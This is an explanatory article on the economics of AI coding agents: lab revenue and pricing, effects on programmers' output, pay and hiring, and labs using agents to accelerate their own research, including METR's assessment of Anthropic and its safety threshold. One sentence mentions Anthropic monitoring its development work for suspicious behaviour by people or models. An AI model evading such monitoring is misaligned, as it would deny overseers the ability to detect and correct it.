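Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July 2026 to $80 billion in October. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined run rate grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, to $105 billion. They cite an estimate that all companies selling generative AI had almost $200 billion in annual revenue, which would give these two more than half.

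If better coding agents caused much of the year's acceleration, growth could slow until models become good enough for another large group of tasks. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

Customers also abandon old models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months before September, according to Lorica, who concludes that each expensive generation has to create enough new demand to pay for itself. A model that cost $6 billion to develop and earned $1 billion a month after serving costs would break even after six months of use and make a profit of $3 billion after nine. If a cheaper equivalent appeared after three months and halved those monthly earnings, the model would have earned only $4.5 billion by the sixth month, $1.5 billion less than it cost.

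The 80% figure is partly encouraging for Anthropic, because those customers replaced one Anthropic model with another. It could also be high because the company was growing fast, or because Anthropic moved users to new versions automatically. It still shows that Anthropic can't keep earning money from an old model the way Borland's successors did from Delphi.

### Token prices and what a price cut costs

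The table below lists Anthropic's prices per million tokens in autumn 2026, according to Sacra. The last column gives the cost of the 30-step bug fix described earlier, with the same discount for rereading stored text.

| Model | Input | Output | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.58 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $1.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $2.92 |

Output costs more than input because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and fast memory is scarce. One fetch can serve many customers if their requests run together, so the cost of a token depends heavily on how busy the computers are. If a server costs $100 an hour and can write 10 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $10 when the server is full and $20 when it is half full.

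PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) points out that a price cut lowers gross margin unless better hardware or busier machines make up for it. Outsiders can't tell from a price list whether a company has become more efficient or is subsidising its customers.

Compute contracts can make price wars worse. If a lab has already paid for a server that would otherwise sit idle, selling its output at $5 per million tokens brings in an extra $50 an hour. A lab that still had to rent the server would lose money at that price. Long-term contracts save Anthropic money while demand is strong, but if several labs overestimate demand at the same time, they will all have idle capacity to sell.

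So far, price cuts have cost Anthropic little. Lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without these reductions, the same usage would have brought in about 3.5% more revenue in the third quarter. These figures don't include business that Anthropic lost to cheaper competitors, and customers might have used its models less at the old prices.

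### What open-weight models do to prices

Any company with suitable computers can sell access to an open-weight model, so sellers compete mainly on price and speed. Moonshot, the Chinese company whose earlier model became the basis of Cursor's Composer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. American companies such as Fireworks run it in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data, which removes one reason to avoid a Chinese model.

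In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model trails the best publicly available closed ones by about three months. Benchmarks may miss differences that matter in long coding tasks, but even a six-month lag would be short for a company that has signed compute contracts running to 2045.

A closed model can still sell for a much higher price if mistakes are expensive. In a hypothetical task, an open-weight model costs $0.30 and succeeds 60% of the time, while a closed model costs $1.50 and succeeds 80% of the time. If each failure takes $10 worth of a programmer's time to fix, the average total cost is $4.30 with the open-weight model and $3.50 with the closed one. The customer saves money by paying five times as much for the tokens, and the closed model would be worth buying at any price up to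 $2.30.

If the open-weight model's success rate rises to 75%, its total cost falls to $2.80, and the most the closed model's maker can charge drops by nearly two thirds, to $0.80, even though the closed model is no worse than before. On harder work, where a failure costs $100, the maker could still charge $5.30. Open-weight models should therefore hurt model makers first on routine jobs, where mistakes are rare or cheap to fix.

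Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, fits this pattern. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Token counts don't measure spending, though, and an expensive model can earn more from fewer tokens.

Harnesses that support several models make these differences easier to act on. In OpenCode, the open-source harness that Anthropic blocked from using Claude subscriptions, a programmer can change the model in the settings and keep everything else. Larger companies can send easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. But they need to test a new model on their own work first, and instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

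Customers that build products on Claude can leave too. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Such losses could hurt Anthropic because its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none provided more than 10%.

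Some customers may be paying Anthropic for access that helps them undercut it. The company estimated that 5–7% of its revenue over those nine months, around $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its rules or terms. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. Cutting off these customers would reduce Anthropic's revenue now but might help it keep its lead for longer.

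### Can the profit last?

Anthropic has a good chance of making larger profits if its sales keep growing, because much of its spending doesn't rise with each customer. A hypothetical lab with fixed costs of $44 billion a year, mostly for developing models, and serving costs of 15% of revenue would lose $10 billion on sales of $40 billion but earn $24 billion on sales of $80 billion. High fixed costs also make it hard for newcomers, who need billions of dollars for development before they have many customers to spread the cost across.

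Price competition can undo this just as fast. If rivals force the larger lab to cut its prices by 30% and usage stays the same, its revenue drops to $56 billion and its profit disappears. To get the $24 billion back, it has to sell 55% more tokens, assuming its fixed costs don't change. Demand for coding has so far grown enough to offset that kind of price cut, because companies find more software to write when it gets cheaper. Lorica doubts that demand for other office work will grow in the same way. An insurer, for example, doesn't get more claims to process by processing them faster.

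Anthropic has room to sell more to its existing customers. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and that it accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. Spending by customers who were already paying a year earlier had risen about ninefold by September. That growth shows that they find the models useful, but not whether they would stay if a rival offered the same quality for less. Many companies already buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them after each new release.

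Model makers will most likely keep good margins on the hardest work for as long as they stay ahead, while competition passes most of the gain from routine work to users. Their profits would then depend on how much customers will pay for the latest few months of progress. They could lose even those margins if two or three labs stay equally good, since each could undercut the others. A lab that pulled far ahead could charge more, and Anthropic plans to use its own models to speed up its research.

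Investors have bet heavily on lasting profits. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers in the offering therefore gained about $14 billion on paper, more than Anthropic's total operating profit to date.

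Sacra lists Anthropic's valuation as $1.5 trillion. A 7% annual return on that would require $105 billion in annual profit. At a 25% net margin, Anthropic would need $420 billion in annual revenue, about six times its third-quarter pace.

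## What employers, programmers and software buyers gain

Employers pay for coding agents because they expect to gain more than the agents cost. If an agent saves 10% of the time of a programmer who costs $150,000 a year, the time saved is worth $15,000 a year. At $200 a month, the agent costs $2,400 a year, so the employer at first keeps $12,600, or 84% of the gain.

The employer may not keep that much for long. The table adds, one at a time, a raise for the programmer, a price cut forced by competition and a bigger bill for the agent. The amounts for the raise and the price cut are invented.

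| | Agent's seller receives | Programmer gains | Software buyers gain | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent costs $200 a month | $2,400 | $0 | $0 | $12,600 |
| Programmer gets a $3,000 raise | $2,400 | $3,000 | $0 | $9,600 |
| Competition cuts prices by $6,000 | $2,400 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $3,600 |
| Agent's bill rises to $856 a month | $10,272 | $3,000 | $6,000 | −$4,272 |

The $856 figure comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which reports that one software company's monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. A programmer who uses that many tokens may well save more than 10% of their time. But at that price the agent has to save almost 7% of their time to pay for itself, compared with 1.6% at $200 a month.

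An employer gains from saved time only if it can use it. If ten programmers each save 10% of their time, nine of them can do the work of ten, and the company saves $150,000 when it doesn't replace the next person who leaves. It can instead keep all ten and get 11% more work done, which pays only if the extra software is worth having. A company with one programmer can't cut its staff by a tenth, so its gain depends on what that person does with an extra half-day a week.

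### How much faster programmers work

The research organisation METR (2026) has run two trials in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Coding agents have improved so much since then that this result is mainly of historical interest.

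METR started the second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. With AI, the returning developers spent 18% less time on tasks and the newcomers 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown. METR considers these estimates unreliable because the developers who expected the most from AI avoided working without it. Some refused to join the trial, which also paid only a third of the earlier hourly rate, and 30–50% of participants said they held back some tasks. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, so METR could not measure exactly how long their tasks took.

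METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. For a programmer who costs $150,000 a year, a 4% saving is worth $6,000 a year and an 18% saving is worth $27,000. An $856 monthly bill comes to about $10,300 a year, which is between the two, so an employer can't tell from the trial whether it is worth paying.

He and colleagues had much more data, though from only one company. They followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

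AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. By their main estimate, AI raised output by 46% at April's level of use. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time in early 2026, and better models or automated code review may have caused some of it. If AI caused the rest too, it raised output by 109%.

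The effect could also be smaller than 46%. Two other statistical methods give average gains from adopting AI of 14% and 18%, compared with 42% from the simplest method, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, so a bank with decades-old programs would probably gain less.

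If AI raised output by 46%, about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests were extra, and each cost roughly $61 in tokens. At $150,000 a year, a programmer who would submit 30 a month without AI costs about $410 per pull request. The extra pull requests are a bargain if they are worth as much as the others, but He and colleagues didn't measure the value of any of them.

Earlier tools seem to have done much less. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) examined more than 80 million contributions to Python projects on GitHub up to 2024. It estimates that AI raised code output by 3.6% and that experienced programmers got nearly all of the gain. At the company in He and colleagues' study, junior and senior engineers gained about equally.

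Menlo Ventures says companies spend $34 billion a year on AI coding tools. To justify that, about 2.3 million programmers would each have to save $15,000 worth of time a year, which seems achievable given how many people use the tools. But managers can usually see how many pull requests a team has merged and not how much profit they brought in, so companies may be paying for activity rather than profit. Employers' profit from agents still has to be inferred from what their programmers produce.

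### Why more code may not be worth more

Suppose an agent takes one hour to build a data dashboard that would have taken a programmer 20 hours, a 20-fold speed-up. If the dashboard is worth only two hours of the programmer's time, nobody would have built it without the agent, so the gain is one hour. METR (2026) used a similar example to explain why its survey of 349 technical workers asked about the value they created with AI rather than their speed. The workers' answers are hard to check, and METR's first trial had already shown that developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

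In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much AI tools increased developers' output, from lines of code to finished releases. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

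| Output | With all three tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Someone has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release, and agents have sped up these steps less than the writing. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of code and human effort that can replace each other only to a small extent. If the two matter equally and both start at 1, their estimate implies

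output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling the code while people put in 20% more effort raises output by 42%. A company that already has agents may therefore gain more from hiring another good reviewer than from buying more tokens. The equal weights are a simplification, and better agents could take over more of the human steps.

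At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company coped partly by checking less. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo didn't rise, but some faults take months to appear. A $500,000 outage would cancel roughly a year's gain from 40 programmers, at $12,600 each.

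Testing can be a limit too. An agent can write tests as quickly as code, but if it has misunderstood what the customer wants, its tests may check for the wrong thing and pass. Coordination also takes time that agents can't easily save. If two teams disagree about how their programs should exchange data, an agent can write both versions in an afternoon, but the teams still have to choose one.

People also have to want the software that gets built. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen sharply since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play, and little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four stores, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

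App stores leave out much of the software that companies write with agents. A program that helps ten accountants close the books a day earlier can be well worth its cost even if no one outside the company uses it. Demirer and colleagues had no data on internal software or on the programs that companies sell to other companies, so their results may understate what employers gain.

### What has happened to programmers' pay and jobs

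Programmers who produce more don't automatically earn more. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, to official records of their earnings and hours. Workers who used AI chatbots fared no differently from similar workers who didn't. The results rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2% by December 2024, and no occupation showed a significant effect.

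That doesn't rule out a small raise. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) had earlier estimated that chatbots saved users 3% of their time on average. A pay rise of just under 2% would give workers almost two thirds of that gain without showing up in the study, although the best estimate is zero. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other work tasks, so employers had the first chance to benefit. The data also end before Anthropic released Claude Code, and a chatbot that answers questions saves a programmer much less work than an agent does.

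More recent American data don't show a general pay rise either. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records through June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers at a time. In the occupations most exposed to AI, base pay grew more slowly among people who stayed with the same employer and starting pay rose slightly faster for older new hires, though neither difference was large. One might expect the faster rise in starting pay if employers were competing for experienced people to direct and review AI's work.

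Young software developers were a partial exception. After ChatGPT appeared, pay for those aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than pay for older developers, though the gap later shrank. This needn't mean anyone got a raise. If a company used to hire one junior developer at $80,000 and another at $100,000, and now hires only the second, average junior pay rises 11%. The data also cover only base pay, so they would miss any gains from bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income at a technology company.

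There is also little sign that developers' weeks have become easier. At He and colleagues' company, the average developer was active on 15.2 days in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Some of that increase may only reflect people submitting more pull requests, since each one leaves a timestamp.

The clearest change is in hiring. Between November 2022 and June 2026, American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

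Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18% to 9%. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. From 2022 to 2024, the difference was 13% in the payroll data but only 2% in a large government survey. The 19% figure is also a poor measure of coding agents' effect, because the pattern is much the same without computer occupations.

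Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in young people's employment in Denmark, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that companies adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. Some employers may still have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people later, or because they lost business to competitors that used AI.

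Evidence from other countries adds to the uncertainty. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year. But fewer contracts ended too, and firms that used AI intensively didn't employ significantly fewer people than other firms. In Canada, a government study found little evidence that AI was to blame for weaker youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

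If AI is responsible for even part of the decline, the people who lose most don't appear in any study of programmers' pay. Someone who would have started as a programmer on $90,000 but takes another job at $60,000 loses $30,000 a year, more than twice the $12,600 an employer gains from one programmer's agent. They also miss the years of practice that would have made them a good reviewer, so a company that saves money by hiring fewer juniors now could pay more for experienced staff later.

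### Whether software gets cheaper or better

Competition should eventually pass some of employers' savings on to customers, but prices could fall too little to notice. Suppose a software company with $50 million in annual revenue employs 100 programmers and saves $12,600 on each. If it passes the whole $1.26 million on to its customers, its prices fall by 2.5%. If token bills are $856 a month for each programmer, the saving shrinks to about $470,000, and prices fall by less than 1%. The effect is small because programmers' pay is only part of what a software company spends, and agents do little to reduce the cost of its sales staff and offices.

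In a survey of about 7,000 French firms carried out between February and April, 31% of those using generative AI said it had already made them more productive (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The firms expected larger gains over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices. They may still have to cut prices if a competitor does. The survey covered manufacturing, construction and many services, so it is weak evidence about software in particular.

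No good study seems to exist yet of how coding agents have affected software prices. Such a study would be hard to do even with a full set of price lists, because they don't show changes in quality. If a program becomes twice as useful while its subscription stays at $50 a month, it is effectively cheaper for the customer. Individual examples can point to higher prices, as JetBrains's planned increase does.

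Quality is no easier to judge. Few changes were reversed at the company He and colleagues studied, which suggests that the AI-written code wasn't obviously broken, but code can work correctly and still be slow or confusing. Demirer and colleagues could judge the quality of apps only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

Much of the gain may never reach software buyers, because many programmers work for banks, shops and manufacturers that write software for their own use. If a bank's programmers become more productive, the benefit may go to its shareholders or, if other banks improve too, to its borrowers.

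Customers can also use agents to replace software they now buy. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for a program that three programmers could replace in a year. At $150,000 each, they would cost $450,000. If maintenance then costs $90,000 a year, the replacement would cost an average of $180,000 a year over five years, so the company should keep buying the program.

Whether agents change that decision depends on which productivity figure applies. If agents made the whole job 2.8 times as productive, matching the increase in commits, the replacement would cost about $64,000 a year before paying for the agents. The seller would have to cut its price by around a third to keep the customer. If the job became only 1.3 times as productive, matching the increase in releases, the replacement would still cost about $138,000, and the seller could keep its price. Buyers can also get discounts without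 replacing anything, as long as the seller believes they could, and a count of cancelled contracts would miss those discounts.

The best-known case of replacement is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that said in 2024 it had stopped using Salesforce's customer-management software. Many people took this as a sign that AI would replace purchased software. But Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained the following year that the company had brought its data together in systems of its own rather than swapping Salesforce for an AI model. He doubted that every company would do the same.

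## AI labs that use coding agents on their own research

AI labs employ programmers too, and can give them coding agents for what it costs to run the model. When the agents save time, an employer such as a bank gets its software sooner. A lab may gain more, because it may get a better model sooner, and that model can help its programmers build the next one.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It argues that, with enough compute, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, but that this isn't inevitable. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that this goal, "closing the loop", is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

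### Selling compute or using it

A lab can sell an agent and use it at the same time, because any number of people can run copies of the same model. But the lab has to divide its servers between running the agent for customers and testing new training methods.

Suppose a lab has 100 servers. The first one it uses for customers earns $99 an hour, and each further one earns $1 less, because the lab has to cut prices to find more buyers. The first server it uses for research adds $129 an hour to expected future profit, and each further one adds $1 less, because researchers test their best ideas first. With an even split, the last server for customers earns $50 an hour and the last one for research adds $80, so the lab should move servers to research. It should stop at 35 for customers and 65 for research, where the last server in each group is worth $65 an hour.

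Now suppose agents help researchers design better experiments, which makes each research server worth $20 more. The best split becomes 25 and 75, and the last server for customers has to earn $75. A better agent can therefore make a lab less willing to sell it.

The value of research is much harder to estimate than the price of tokens. If a new model would earn an extra $1 billion a month, finishing it a week early would be worth about $230 million. If extra compute has a 60% chance of saving that week, the lab should use the compute for research unless customers would pay more than $138 million for it.

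Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so the company seems to value research highly. It still needs sales because more revenue means more money for compute, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A lab that sold nothing would have to persuade investors to pay for all of its research.

The same reasoning applies to the agents a lab's own staff use. A researcher's tokens cost the lab little more than electricity when servers would otherwise sit idle, but when every server is full, they cost whatever a customer would have paid for them. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, as Rijo reported, so its servers were probably full for much of that time.

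### What happened to Google's in-house tools

Other technology companies have kept strong tools for their own programmers. Google stores most of its code in one enormous repository and has built its own tools to manage it. Its build system, Blaze, works out which parts of a program a change affects, rebuilds only those, and reuses results from colleagues' builds. An internal search engine lets programmers find every use of a function. If such tools saved 5% of the time of 20,000 programmers who each cost $200,000 a year, they would be worth $200 million a year.

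The ideas spread as people changed jobs. Former Google employees helped write similar build systems at Twitter and Facebook, and both companies released them as open source. Google released its own version, Bazel, in 2015. Google had also run a public code search engine for several years. After Google closed it, the engineer Russ Cox published an explanation of how it worked, and other companies later sold code search to businesses.

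Keeping a tool private can also let someone else set the standard. In 2004 Google published a description of MapReduce, its system for processing large amounts of data on many computers, but did not release the program itself. Outsiders used the description to write Hadoop, which became the standard. By the time Google was selling cloud computing, many customers had built their systems around Hadoop. This helps explain why Google released Kubernetes as open source. A company that uses a popular open tool can also hire people who already know it.

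An AI lab can protect a model better than Google could protect Blaze, because an engineer who leaves can take ideas to a new employer but not the thousands of chips needed to train a model. But a secret model loses value much faster. Blaze was useful for years, whereas a model kept private for a year might be worse than the ones rivals sell. Blaze also did little to help Google write a better build system, so its benefits didn't compound.

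### Where agents help in the research cycle

AI researchers think of a way to improve a model, write the code to test it, run experiments and analyse the results to decide what to try next. Agents now do most of the coding. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

Agents also do well when a computer can check the answer. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports average speed-ups of 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

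Models have improved more slowly at choosing what to try next. Anthropic showed its models research sessions up to the point where a researcher took a wrong turn. Opus 4.5 suggested a better next step in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 64% five months later. This doesn't mean the models had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the researchers were wrong.

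Agents can start experiments, watch them and restart the ones that fail, but a training run that needs three days of computing still takes three days. The example below shows how this limits the total gain, assuming that agents make coding and analysis ten times faster and don't speed up anything else.

| Stage | Days without agents | Days with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 15 | 15 |
| Code | 40 | 4 |
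| Experiments | 25 | 25 |
| Analysis | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

Coding and analysis were 60% of the work, so the whole project speeds up by

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 1 / 0.46 ≈ 2.2 times

Even if coding and analysis took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. Experiments now take more than half the time. Doubling their speed would save another 12.5 days, whereas making the coding ten times faster again would save less than four. Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by running several projects at once, but then they need more chips.

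Google reported a real case of the same arithmetic in May 2025, when it said that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made one important piece of the code for training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That code must have taken only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving is still valuable when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

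METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account of how much AI speeds up a lab's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

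METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It measured progress by how fast scores rose on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It was less sure what this meant for messier work. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on more and more benchmarks,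 which makes further progress harder to measure.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump with the release of Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, could explain the data on public models alone. Including data on Anthropic's newer internal models makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

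METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

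Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Halfway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities. METR disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

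The result surprised many people who follow the subject. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 at 20%, and people with strong forecasting records put it at 8%. Those forecasts used a different measure of progress, so a doubling in 2026 doesn't directly show that they were too low.

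### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects one year of progress to match two years at the earlier baseline pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic would also meet the threshold if one model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but it says its models aren't close to that.

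Anthropic twice changed what it said about the threshold in about two weeks. In its original prospectus on October 26, it said it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2 it added that it had already noticed one late, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

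Anthropic may have been close to the twofold threshold for months. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner adds that METR got 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by that date. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

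Investors would probably welcome faster research, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to report it just before selling shares. But it could face lawsuits if it misled them. It hasn't published the forecasts behind its decision. The policy also makes research more expensive at this stage. Anthropic plans to record its critical AI-development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

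### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Fortune reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's engineers were producing roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. Some of that code goes into products such as Claude Code, which may raise sales without improving the next model. Agents may also write more lines than a person would for the same job, and they make it easy to build things nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A better training method, by contrast, may need only 20 new lines.

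Even if every line were useful, research wouldn't speed up eightfold. Suppose that coding and the rest of a researcher's work matter equally, and that each can partly make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output is then

output = √(code × other work)

Eight times the code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive. Research also needs compute for experiments. If researchers' work and compute matter equally too, 2.8 times the work with the same compute makes algorithms improve √2.8, or 1.7, times as fast. Models also get better because labs train them with more compute. If that normally accounts for half of all progress and doesn't speed up, models improve about 1.3 times as fast:

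½ × 1.7 + ½ × 1 ≈ 1.3

If half of the new code is useless, the result falls to 1.2. Both figures are below METR's estimate, perhaps because agents also help with ideas and analysis, because they had become more useful by October, or because the model is wrong. A lab can't work out the speed of its research by counting lines of code. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap among GitHub developers, whose lines of code rose far more than their finished releases.

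### Whether compute limits the acceleration

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) does this calculation in reverse. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose progress is normally 100 points a year, half from better algorithms and half from more training compute. To double the total while compute growth stays the same, algorithms must contribute 150 points instead of 50, so they have to improve three times as fast. If researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally, that takes nine times as much work, since √9 = 3. Allowing for uncertainty in these assumptions, Cotra estimates a range of 4 to 9 times.

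The figure should also rise over time, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and faster progress uses them up sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that AI's effect must now be equivalent to making each researcher think, read and write ten times faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12 times. That agreement is only weak support, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions.

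Cotra's result depends on how well researchers' work can replace compute. The table shows what happens if agents increase research work tenfold while compute for experiments stays the same. It again assumes that half of normal progress comes from algorithms.

| How well work replaces compute | Algorithms improve | Models improve | Limit for models with unlimited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly well | 3.2 times as fast | 2.1 times as fast | None |
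| Poorly | 1.8 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 1.5 times |
| Very poorly | 1.3 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast | 1.1 times |

The first row uses the square-root formula. The other rows use the formula from Demirer and colleagues' model of code and human effort, with an exponent of −1 for "poorly" and their value of −3 for "very poorly".

Economists and AI researchers disagree about which row is closest to the truth. Tom Davidson and colleagues have argued that compute needn't stop a rapid acceleration, partly because more efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question with data from several AI companies, but got opposite answers depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If methods that work on small models often fail on big ones, researchers need big experiments,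 and clever work can't replace the chips needed to run them. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other development work rather than for the final training of the models it released.

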